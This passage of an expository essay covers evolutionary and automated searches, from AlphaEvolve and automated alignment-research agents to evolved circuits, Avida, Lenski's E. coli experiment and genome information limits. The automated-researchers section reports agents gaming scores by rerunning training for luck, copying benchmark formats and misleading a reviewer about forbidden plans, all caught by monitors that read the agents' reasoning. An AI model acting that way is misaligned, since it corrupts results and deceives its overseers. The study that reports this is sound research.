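3. One of Google's Gemini models suggests an edit.
4. The system runs the edited program and scores it.
5. Promising programs go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

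Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made one important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster and reduced total training time by 1%. Those figures imply that this part had taken up about 5% of the time. The change speeds up the arithmetic but, apart from rounding, does not alter the results. So although an outer loop helped to train Gemini, this change should have added almost nothing to the network that needs to be explained.

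ASI-Arch, also from 2025, applied language models to architecture search. Its agents proposed designs for linear attention, wrote and ran the code, and recorded lessons for later attempts. Its developers claimed 106 state-of-the-art architectures from 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU-hours, and compared the result to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The comparison is hard to justify because an average of 11 GPU-hours per experiment is enough to train only small models, and some of the winners may have scored well only because of their random seeds. Other groups would need to retrain the winners with new seeds and at larger sizes to determine how many of the 106 are real improvements.

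Using a language model as the proposer also changes what selection bits measure. A random mutation contains no knowledge of what works, so any knowledge in the result must come from selection or the starting program. A language model's proposal also draws on what the model learned from its training data. Picking the best of 150 proposals still adds at most 7.2 bits, but the chosen proposal may contain thousands of bits of design that existed before the search began. Tracing the origin of that design then leads back to the language model's training and to the papers that people wrote.

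### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described agents that run training experiments to correct bad behaviour in other models. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The study covers ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each kind, the agents try to improve an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters:

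1. Four agents survey the published research and write summaries of known methods.
2. Five researcher agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the results so far, then chooses a method.
3. The agent writes a "mini-paper" that explains the method and the motivation for it. The text is frozen before any results exist.
4. One monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions. Another rejects the method if the code differs materially from the mini-paper.
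5. The method trains the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.
6. A separate program scores the model and posts the result to a shared forum and leaderboard.
7. The agent starts again with a fresh session and a file of notes, for up to 48 hours in total.

The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new model has closed:

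closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

An improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. The final score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent can't score well by concentrating on the easiest one.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best score is also too high, as the paper acknowledges, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

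The methods may also have harmful side effects that the study's checks would miss. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These drops passed the check because its sample was too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. This shows that a language model running an outer loop can shape the behaviour of another model close to the frontier.

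Byrnes's point about human design applies here too, because the agents mostly chose and adapted methods that people had invented. In the sycophancy experiments, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, an established technique that trains a model to favour one answer over another.

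### What a written reason is worth

The agents' search history is mostly text, so it takes little storage. Chen, Wen and Kirchner analysed 1,601 mini-papers. If each took up 100 kilobytes with its code, they would total 160 megabytes, while a single trained model with 2 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes. The history is also practical to replay. At half an hour each, all 1,601 training runs would take about 800 hours on one chip.

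This history includes a reason for each attempt, unlike a list of settings and scores. Freezing the mini-paper in advance prevents an agent from inventing a justification after it sees the score, and the second monitor checks that the description matches the code. Neither step tests whether the reason is correct. For instance, an agent might describe its code accurately and sincerely write that a new loss function will make a model more honest, when all of the improvement comes from the cleaner data it used at the same time.

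Some of the stated reasons were insincere. Monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, although they could have missed others. In 26 cases, the agent trained the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent created training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts did more than one of these. One agent planned to describe its data as generic so that the reviewer would not notice what the data imitated. The monitors caught these cases by reading the agents' private reasoning as well as the text they submitted, whereas a log of only the mini-papers would have contained the false reasons without the reasoning that exposed them.

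The study tested whether the written history helps the search. On sycophancy, removing the shared forum reduced the share of the gap that the agents closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature survey reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition had only one run, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner call these results suggestive. In Google DeepMind's tests of AlphaEvolve on two mathematical problems, results also got worse without the background information in the prompt. But text can help a search even if its explanations are wrong, for example when a forum post shares working code but gives the wrong reason why it works.

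Later methods were more complicated and scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score was weaker or even reversed. This weakens the evidence that the added parts helped. Larger training sets did not improve scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested restrictions on the training objective and on the data, and concluded that the objective mattered more.

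Checking a particular mini-paper would require removing the component that supposedly makes its method work, retuning the rest, and then trying that component in a simpler method, as Real and colleagues did with their evolved code. This is practical because each run takes 30 minutes. The result would not depend on whether the agent was honest about its reasons.

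## Evolved circuits, digital organisms and bacteria with recorded histories

Keeping a full search history takes effort, and three experiments outside machine learning provide some of the best evidence of what it can reveal that the finished product cannot. In each, selection produced something puzzling, and enough of the record survived for researchers to test their explanations against it. They worked out most of how each system functions by examining and altering the system itself. To find out why it had that form and not another, they often needed its ancestors, and sometimes they had to rerun the search.

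### A circuit that keeps time without a clock

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used selection to design an electronic circuit, and tested every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. The search could vary 1,800 bits, which configured a corner of 10 by 10 cells.

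The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The search went like this:

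1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the chip, play five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and score the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. Keep the best string unchanged. Make the other 49 by copying and mixing existing strings, favouring those with high scores, with an average of 2.7 random changes in each.
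4. Repeat from step 2 for 5,000 generations.

This took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and the last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100. Earlier attempts, which scored circuits only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed. Stepwise selection needs a score that rewards partial progress, which the average voltage provided.

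Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and only 32 of the 100 did. Some of these 32 had no connected path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit work less well, and in one case fail badly. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly across the 10 °C temperature range that occurred during the search. When Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. Moving the design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The design also worked less well on a second chip of the same model.

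The 1,800 bits describe the design completely, but the circuit's behavior also depends on the physical properties of one small patch of silicon. In a trained network, by contrast, the architecture and parameters determine the output, apart from rounding.

### What Thompson and Layzell could explain

In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, Thompson and Paul Layzell later investigated how the circuit works. They drew it as a diagram of ordinary logic gates, routed internal signals to the chip's pins, measured its power consumption, simulated it and rebuilt it from separate small chips. They divided it into three parts, called A, B and C.

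A tone reaches the circuit as a series of pulses, each lasting 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. Parts A and B settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse. Part C holds steady too, so Thompson and Layzell could detect no activity in the circuit for nearly the whole pulse. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output takes the right value for the pulse's length. They suspected that very brief signals were still circulating, but a detector they built on the chip found none.

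Thompson and Layzell did find out what happens after the pulse. Part A starts to oscillate, and how it starts depends on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady output, a step that Thompson and Layzell reproduced in simulation. They could also explain why cells with no connection to the output mattered. These cells lie along or beside the paths that carry signals from part A to parts B and C, and changing the delays on those paths in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

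Thompson and Layzell could not explain how part A's starting state depends on the length of the pulse. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit showed this dependence, so the cause must be some property of the original chip. They guessed that a stray electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away during the pulse, and they ruled out several alternatives, including heat produced by the circuit itself.

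The search history helped with this question about mechanism. Thompson and Layzell examined the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. An effect that is hidden inside part A of the final circuit was therefore visible at this ancestor's output. The ancestor's parent always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should not matter, such as where a cell took an input that it did not use. This was further evidence that the timing depends on the silicon and not on the logic.

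Thompson and Layzell could still only use the history to identify the step at which the timing ability appeared, not what that step had changed physically. A fuller record of the search would not have helped much, but better measurements of the chip might have. If the cause was a stray charge, it would be an ordinary one, and nothing they found suggests that the circuit lacks an efficient explanation.

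A partial explanation was still useful. Some circuits work normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, and a search that tests each candidate for five seconds cannot detect this. Thompson and Layzell did not know how this circuit measures time, but they concluded that it was very unlikely to develop such a fault because every pulse returns its logic to the same fixed state.

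### Programs with a complete family tree

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied a search with no hidden hardware effects and a complete record of ancestors. They used Avida, software in which short programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself.

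A program ran faster if it performed any of nine logic functions on 32-bit numbers. The simplest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever the bits of two numbers match and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one logic instruction, nand, which outputs a 0 if both its inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nands, as well as instructions that move the data. The shortest version the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

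EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In one of these, Lenski and colleagues traced every mutation from the ancestor to the first program that performed EQU. The offspring differed from its parent in 111 generations. Of these changes, 45 were beneficial, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful.

One harmful mutation, at step 110, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest rewarded functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals had this version of the program, and in one of them the next mutation produced EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, or whether that mutation had survived only because a very good one happened to follow, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the program that performed EQU. EQU disappeared. In five of the 23 populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five EQU depended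 on it.

They also replaced each of the program's 60 instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. In 35 cases the program could no longer perform EQU, and 22 of those instructions were also necessary for simpler functions. Anyone with a copy of the program could run these tests without knowing its ancestry. However, testing one instruction at a time can miss parts that substitute for one another. One evolved program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, fewer than the hand-written version, because it had such backups.

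The 35 instructions needed for EQU accumulated over the lineage. Eight came from the original ancestor, and 26 of the other 27 had appeared before any program in the lineage performed EQU. Earlier selection had mostly built the necessary code for other purposes, and the last mutation completed it. The removal tests could also give the false impression that all 35 instructions had to appear together, because losing any one of them destroys the function.

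A single lineage can also mislead people, because it does not show which of its steps were necessary. Lenski and colleagues therefore repeated the search with ten populations in each of 36 environments that left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded. EQU evolved in at least one population in every environment, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these produced more distinct programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

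| Finding about EQU | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It depends on 35 of the program's 60 instructions | The first program to perform it |
| It shares 22 of these with simpler functions | The first program to perform it |
| 26 of the newly evolved instructions were there before it | The lineage |
| It depended on a mutation that was harmful at first | The lineage, and a test that reversed the mutation |
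| No particular simpler function is necessary | New searches |
| It did not evolve without rewards for simpler functions | New searches |

As in Real and colleagues' work on AutoML-Zero, the strongest evidence about causes came from searches that the researchers had deliberately changed.

### Bacteria from the freezer

In 1988 Richard Lenski also began the best-known evolution experiment with living organisms, using 12 identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers transfer a hundredth of each population to fresh medium, where it grows back over six or seven generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive.

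The medium contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about 12 times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces the high citrate level to a 1950 recipe for a procedure involving penicillin. Later laboratories used the recipe for other purposes and never changed it. After about 31,000 generations, or 15 years, bacteria in one of the 12 populations began to use the citrate.

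Perhaps an extremely rare mutation occurred there, and could just as well have occurred on the first day. Or earlier mutations may have made the change possible. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had proposed replaying the tape of life to see whether the same species would evolve again, but he thought nobody could perform the experiment, according to *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018). Frozen ancestors make a small version possible. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008), Blount, Borland and Lenski restarted evolution from bacteria of different ages. If only luck mattered, old and recent bacteria should have been equally likely to evolve citrate use.

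Citrate use evolved 17 times in the replays, from only 13 of the 270 starting bacteria, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. By then the population had split into three long-lasting branches. Among the bacteria that researchers could assign to a branch, 8 of the 37 from the branch that evolved citrate use in the original experiment produced descendants that could use citrate, compared with 4 of the 152 from the other two.

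When the replays showed that history mattered, nobody yet knew how the trait worked. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) then identified the mechanism by sequencing 29 genomes. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell in exchange for other substances such as succinate. The gene is normally off when oxygen is present. In the citrate users, a copying accident had duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, which placed one copy of *citT* behind the promoter of a different gene, *rnk*. A promoter is a piece of DNA that switches on the genes after it, and this one is active when oxygen is present.

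To test this, Blount and colleagues put the *rnk* promoter in front of *citT* in a related bacterium that could not use citrate, and the bacterium gained a very weak ability to do so. They also isolated 13 bacteria that had descended from a citrate user but lost the ability, and all 13 had lost the duplication.

The ability to use citrate was at first too weak to be much use. In 2012 Blount and colleagues attributed its improvement mainly to extra copies of the duplicated section. Later work pointed to a mutation that switches on another gene, *dctA*, whose protein brings the exported succinate back into the cell, where it can be traded for more citrate. Quandt and colleagues (2015) report in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* that bacteria with just the *citT* duplication and the *dctA* mutation can make full use of citrate. That two mutations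 are enough does not explain why they took 15 years to appear, or why 11 other populations did not acquire them.

The replays also helped separate the necessary parts of the mechanism from the accidental ones. Blount and colleagues examined 19 bacteria that had evolved citrate use again, and every one had a mutation affecting *citT*. Eight had duplications like the original, but no two of these began and ended at the same places. In six others, a mobile piece of DNA had landed next to *citT* and brought a promoter with it. The rest had other rearrangements. Switching on *citT* in the presence of oxygen is evidently the usual route to citrate use, but many different mutations can do it. The original bacteria use the *rnk* promoter because the duplication that supplied it happened to occur and survive.

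Some features of the later bacteria would be especially hard to explain without their ancestors. An early mutation in *gltA*, the gene for an enzyme in the cell's central metabolism, made the enzyme more active. According to Quandt and colleagues, this helped the bacteria grow on acetate and also made it easier for citrate use to evolve. When they removed the mutation from the earliest known citrate user, the *citT* duplication became very harmful. But once the bacteria could grow well on citrate, the extra enzyme activity became a disadvantage, and further mutations in *gltA* reduced it. Someone who had only a late bacterium would find one change in the gene that raises the enzyme's activity and another that lowers it, without the history that explains why each was useful when it arose.

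### The dispute over the 15-year delay

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, challenged the claim that citrate use depends on a long history. They kept ordinary *E. coli* for long periods in conditions where using citrate was a great advantage, and citrate users soon evolved. The mutations were of the same kind as in Lenski's experiment. They gave *citT* new promoters and added copies of *citT* and *dctA*. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the trait had seemed rare only because of the conditions in Lenski's laboratory. They added that no new genetic information had evolved, since the bacteria already had both genes.

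In *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016) asked whether the delay in evolving citrate use showed any dependence on history, or resulted only from intermittent selection for it. In the daily routine, the bacteria go without glucose for 16 to 18 hours before receiving more, whereas in direct-selection experiments they may have only citrate for days or weeks. Blount and Lenski criticized the commentary on Lenski's blog. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, the journalist Ashley Taylor judged that the debate was more about semantics than science.

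*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) points out that biologists use "contingency" both for an event that is unlikely and for an event that depends on an earlier one. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that citrate use is not unlikely to evolve in every environment. It could still have depended on earlier mutations in Lenski's environment, and the replays suggest that it did.

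Leon and colleagues tested this directly by inserting a *citT* gene with the *rnk* promoter into bacteria from different points in the population's history. Each modified strain then competed with an otherwise matching strain without the active gene. The table shows how the gene affected competitive fitness along the lineage that eventually evolved citrate use.

| Bacteria | Effect of switching on *citT* |
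|---|---|
| The ancestor and two early strains | +1.7% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% |
| Generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4% |

The fitness measurements suggest that the lineage first became less prepared and then recovered, rather than gradually becoming better prepared as the replays had suggested. The gene may have been slightly useful on the first day, although the benefit in the ancestor alone was only 1.0%, close to the smallest difference that the test can detect. Later mutations that helped the bacteria live on glucose made the gene harmful, and still later ones made it useful again.

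Leon and colleagues think that early citrate users would have lost to competitors even if switching on *citT* was already slightly useful in the ancestor. In the first few thousand generations, many common mutations improved growth on glucose by much more than 1% or 2%. A lineage with a weak ability to use citrate would probably have died out before it acquired the *dctA* mutation. By generation 29,000, the easy improvements had mostly run out, and an advantage of 2.4% was among the best still available. Leon and colleagues base this on two models of how large a typical successful mutation was at each stage, so the evidence is less direct than for the changes in the table.

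If they are right, the surviving lineage does not fully explain the timing, which also depended on competitors in the search history that left no descendants. A record of only the winning bacteria and their ancestors would show that switching on *citT* was slightly useful at the start, and the long delay would look like bad luck.

This account also explains the rapid results of 2016. When citrate is the only food, a bacterium that can use it a little will outcompete one that cannot grow at all, whatever other mutations either has, so the harmful middle period and the competition for glucose no longer matter. Researchers found the same main genes involved in both settings, so the mechanistic explanation applies to both, although the historical explanation of the delay applies only to Lenski's conditions.

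The other 11 populations had still not evolved citrate use after more than 60,000 generations, nearly twice as long as the successful one took. Competition from better mutations has eased in all of them, but all 12 populations acquired mutations in *nadR*, a gene that affects central metabolism. In the successful population, this happened at about the time when switching on *citT* became harmful. Switching on *citT*, the first step towards using citrate, may therefore still be harmful in the other populations. Researchers could test this by inserting the active gene into them, as Leon and colleagues did with the ancestors of the citrate users.

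## How much search biological evolution did and how much information it kept

Lenski's bacteria evolved in 12 small populations over a few decades. Animal brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years and across far more individuals, so they are a good example of how large a search can get. Each animal is a candidate in that search, and its brain's learning during its life is the inner loop. Almost none of that learning passes to its offspring, apart from what parents teach. The offspring inherit DNA, and human DNA holds less data than a small language model.

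### The evolution anchor

The best-known estimate of the size of this search comes from a forecast about AI. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to predict how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world economy. One of her six reference points, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animal brains performed from the first neurons to modern humans. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. She calculates it like this:

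1. **Time.** Nearly all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared when animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 10^16 seconds.
2. **Animals.** Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, which are tiny worms, are alive at any moment. Cotra takes 10^21 as the average population over the whole period.
3. **Computation per animal.** The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. Cotra assumes that a worm like this performs 10,000 FLOP per second.
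4. **Total.** 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra uses nematodes to represent all animals because there are so many of them. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the nematodes' 10^25, and for most of the 600 million years there were no people. The training run for AlphaStar, a game-playing system, was the most expensive of 2019 and used about 10^23 FLOP, which the nematodes perform in a hundredth of a second.

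Cotra says that she did not investigate these figures very thoroughly. The nematode population alone is uncertain by a factor of 100. She also leaves out the cells that carried signals before true neurons existed, and notes that simulating the smallest animals' DNA might take more computation than simulating their nerves. In her forecast, she spread the probability around 10^41 with a standard deviation of about five powers of ten, and gave the hypothesis a weight of 10%. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the forecast underestimated how fast AI developers' effective computation would grow, but that doesn't affect how much computation animals did.

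The 10^41 FLOP figure counts the whole search, most of which happened outside our surviving lineage. Today's nematodes, for example, have no human descendants. Even if every mother in one person's maternal line over the past 600 million years had had a modern human brain, the line would have performed only 10^16 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second = 10^31 FLOP, a ten-billionth of the total. The full lineage is much wider, because everyone has two parents, four grandparents and so on, but it still excludes every species that is not an ancestor of ours.

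### The cost of an environment, and what a designer could save

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that nobody could repeat evolution by simulating neurons alone. What a neuron does depends on what the animal sees and touches, so the computer would also have to simulate the animal's world, just as the Go-playing program AlphaGo needed a Go board. Sempere does not know how detailed that world would have to be, but suggests a range from the video game Minecraft, which needs about 500 billion FLOP per second, to a planet with a realistic atmosphere, which might need far more computing power than existing supercomputers have.

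The size of this correction depends on how many animals can share a simulated world. Running one copy of Minecraft for all 600 million years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* gives as the low end of Sempere's correction. That is too small to change the total of 10^41. But one copy could not hold 10^21 worms. If every worm needed its own, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times Cotra's figure. One commenter on Sempere's post thought neither side's argument was detailed enough to settle the matter. Sempere's correction applies to the computation needed to repeat evolution on a computer. Real evolution did not have to compute its environment, so 10^41 FLOP can still be a reasonable measure of the computation that brains did.

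Cotra expects that a designed search could need much less computation than evolution did. Population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, and they were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a very noisy score, because a well-adapted animal may die in a flood. A designer could test the desired ability directly, so by Hu and Tang's formula, more of each winner's measured lead would come from ability rather than luck. Machine learning has already produced good object recognition and motor control with a tiny fraction of the computation that animals used while these abilities evolved.

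But a designer also needs a search space that contains a good solution and a method that can find it. Lin points out in *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin (linkpost)* that nobody knows how to specify such a space for general intelligence, so evolution's total may not be a safe upper limit on the computation needed. The searches over architectures and programs support her point, because random candidates did well only where people had designed the search space carefully. Animal evolution started with cells and a genetic code that had already been evolving for billions of years, and Cotra's total includes none of that earlier search.

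### The capacity of the genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is less than half the size of a typical language model with a billion parameters. But capacity is a poor guide to complexity, since mice and humans, as Cotra notes, have genomes of essentially the same size.

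Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, think the genome probably contains far less than 6 billion bits of information, because much of the sequence is partly random. How much of the genome is functional is disputed, partly because people define "functional" in two ways. A broad definition counts any DNA that takes part in a biochemical process, which includes most of the genome. A stricter definition counts only the DNA that selection has shaped, because DNA can be chemically active without affecting survival, and selection will not preserve the sequence of such DNA.

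Hledík and colleagues use a version of the stricter definition that does not require a sharp line between functional and useless DNA. They imagine evolution running again under identical conditions. If selection strongly favours particular letters at n positions, those positions will come out the same each time, while the others will differ by chance. The genome then contains 2n bits of information. For example, if selection had fixed one letter in ten, the human genome would hold 600 million bits. A position where selection makes one letter only somewhat more likely than the others contributes a fraction of a bit.

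### Speed limits on selection

The geneticist Motoo Kimura defined the amount of genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance (*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, 1961). Surprise accounting measures surprise in the same way.

Later, R. P. Worden argued that evolution has a speed limit of around one bit per generation for mammals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, gives a simple version of the argument in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If a couple has 16 children and the population stays the same size, on average only two of those children will reproduce. Narrowing 16 down to two provides three bits of information. Most mammals have fewer offspring, and luck decides many of the deaths, so one bit is more realistic. That bit is spread across all the genes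 under selection. At one bit per generation and one generation per year, 600 million years of evolution would accumulate 600 million bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity.

Yudkowsky also argued that mutation limits how much information selection can preserve. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, he assumed that removing one harmful mutation requires about one death. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation. One bit of selection could then protect only about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes, about 3% of the human genome.

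Sexual reproduction can raise the speed limit a lot, as the physicist David MacKay showed with a simple model. Each position in the genome is either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good positions it has. The fitter half of each generation reproduces. With 10,000 positions set at random, the average animal has 5,000 good ones, and the standard deviation is 50. The fitter half have about 40 more good positions than average. Sexual reproduction mixes their genes, which keeps the higher average and restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain nearly as much again. Asexual offspring are copies of their parents, so the variation soon runs out and further gains depend on new mutations. In this model, an asexual population gains about one bit per generation, while a sexual one gains roughly the square root of the number of positions, or 100 bits in this case.

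### A more general bound

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that applies to both kinds of population:

ΔD ≤ k × N × C

ΔD is the information that a population gains in one generation. To define it, they compare how likely each possible state of the population is with selection and without it, and measure the difference in bits. N is the number of individuals, and k is the number of parents selected for each offspring: one in asexual reproduction and two in sexual reproduction. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally the individuals reproduce:

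C = the sum over all genotypes of x × w × log₂ w

Here x is the share of the population with a given genotype, and w is their expected number of offspring divided by the population's average. If everyone has the same prospects, every w is 1 and C is zero. (Where chance could have led the population to several different states, the bound uses the average C.)

For example, suppose that half of a sexual population of 10,000 carries a gene that gives them 1% more offspring. Then w is about 1.005 for the carriers and 0.995 for the rest, so C is about 0.000018 bits. The population can gain at most

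2 × 10,000 × 0.000018 = 0.36 bits

in that generation. The bound is closely related to the limit on choosing the best of N candidates. At the other extreme, if only one individual is allowed to reproduce, C is log₂ N, so each choice of a parent adds at most log₂ N bits.

This bound can be far higher than one bit per generation, because Kimura and Worden assumed that selection determines the outcome with no role for chance. That assumption makes selection look very inefficient. Suppose a new gene appears in one individual out of 100, and selection lets only that individual reproduce. In an asexual population, all 100 offspring then have the same parent, and each choice of parent is worth 6.6 bits. But the gene would have taken over one time in 100 by luck, so the final result is also worth only 6.6 bits, and 99% of the selection was redundant. Weak selection wastes much less, because it changes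 the odds of the final result without forcing the population down an improbable path. It can accumulate up to N bits per unit of cost, compared with as little as one bit for very strong selection.

Weak selection also preserves information better. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 genetic positions, where the favourable version at each position increased the expected number of offspring by 1%. Each position held 0.088 bits, meaning it had the favourable version about two-thirds of the time instead of half. Together the positions held 88 bits, and keeping them took only 0.0012 bits per generation.

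Their formulas also show why Yudkowsky's 25-megabyte limit is too strict. With a mutation rate of μ per position, strong selection preserves about 0.69/μ bits per unit of cost. For mammals this is about 70 million bits, or 9 megabytes, which is not far from his figure. But weak selection can preserve up to N/μ bits when mutations are rare. In a population of 10,000, that is a trillion bits, more than 150 times the capacity of the human genome. So mutation does not force the genome's information down to 3% of its capacity, though the real figure may be no higher. The formula assumes that positions do not interfere with one another. In the simulations, populations without recombination (the mixing of parents' genes) preserved less information at any given cost, as did sexual populations under strong selection.

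### The genomic bottleneck

A complete wiring diagram of the human brain would contain far more information than the genome can hold. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that listing the connections of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would take at least 10^15 bits, which is 100,000 to a million times the genome's capacity. *Lost in translation* cites a lower estimate of 10^14 bits for the whole brain, at one bit per synapse, which is still more than 10,000 times the genome's capacity. In the worm *C. elegans*, a table of which of its 302 neurons connect takes about 90,000 bits, while the genome can hold about 200 million.

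Anthony Zador, one of Shuvaev's co-authors, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He argues that since the human genome cannot list the brain's connections, it must contain rules for growing them. A very short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can specify a grid of any size. But a uniform grid would not enable a spider to build a web soon after birth, as spiders can. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles that head for the sea. The rules must therefore be short and still produce circuits for particular tasks.

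*Lost in translation* goes further and concludes from the gap that much of the brain's functional organisation cannot be the same in everyone. The storage figures alone do not prove this, because the grid rule would produce the same wiring in every brain. They show only that the genome cannot specify 10^14 independent connections. Any wiring detail that no short rule generates must come from chance events during growth or from experience.

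Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether short rules can produce useful circuits by compressing artificial neural networks. They gave every unit in a network a binary label, ten digits long in the simplest case. A second, much smaller network served as the genome. It received the labels of two units and calculated the weight of the connection between them. The procedure was:

1. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly on its task.
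2. Train the genome network to reproduce the large network's new weights from the labels.
3. Use the genome network to generate a complete set of weights, which will only approximate the trained ones.
4. Return to step 1, starting the large network from the generated weights.

At the end, they generated the large network once more and tested it before any further training. The table shows the results on two image tasks. Each task has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

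| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Compression worked even better on the video game BeamRider, where a network with 3.3 million parameters still played almost as well as a fully trained one after being compressed about 3,500 times. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, the main experiments compressed the network only 4.9 times, but the compressed runners moved normally, while ordinary training often produced runners that tumbled on their heads or slid along on their backs. The compressed runners also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%.

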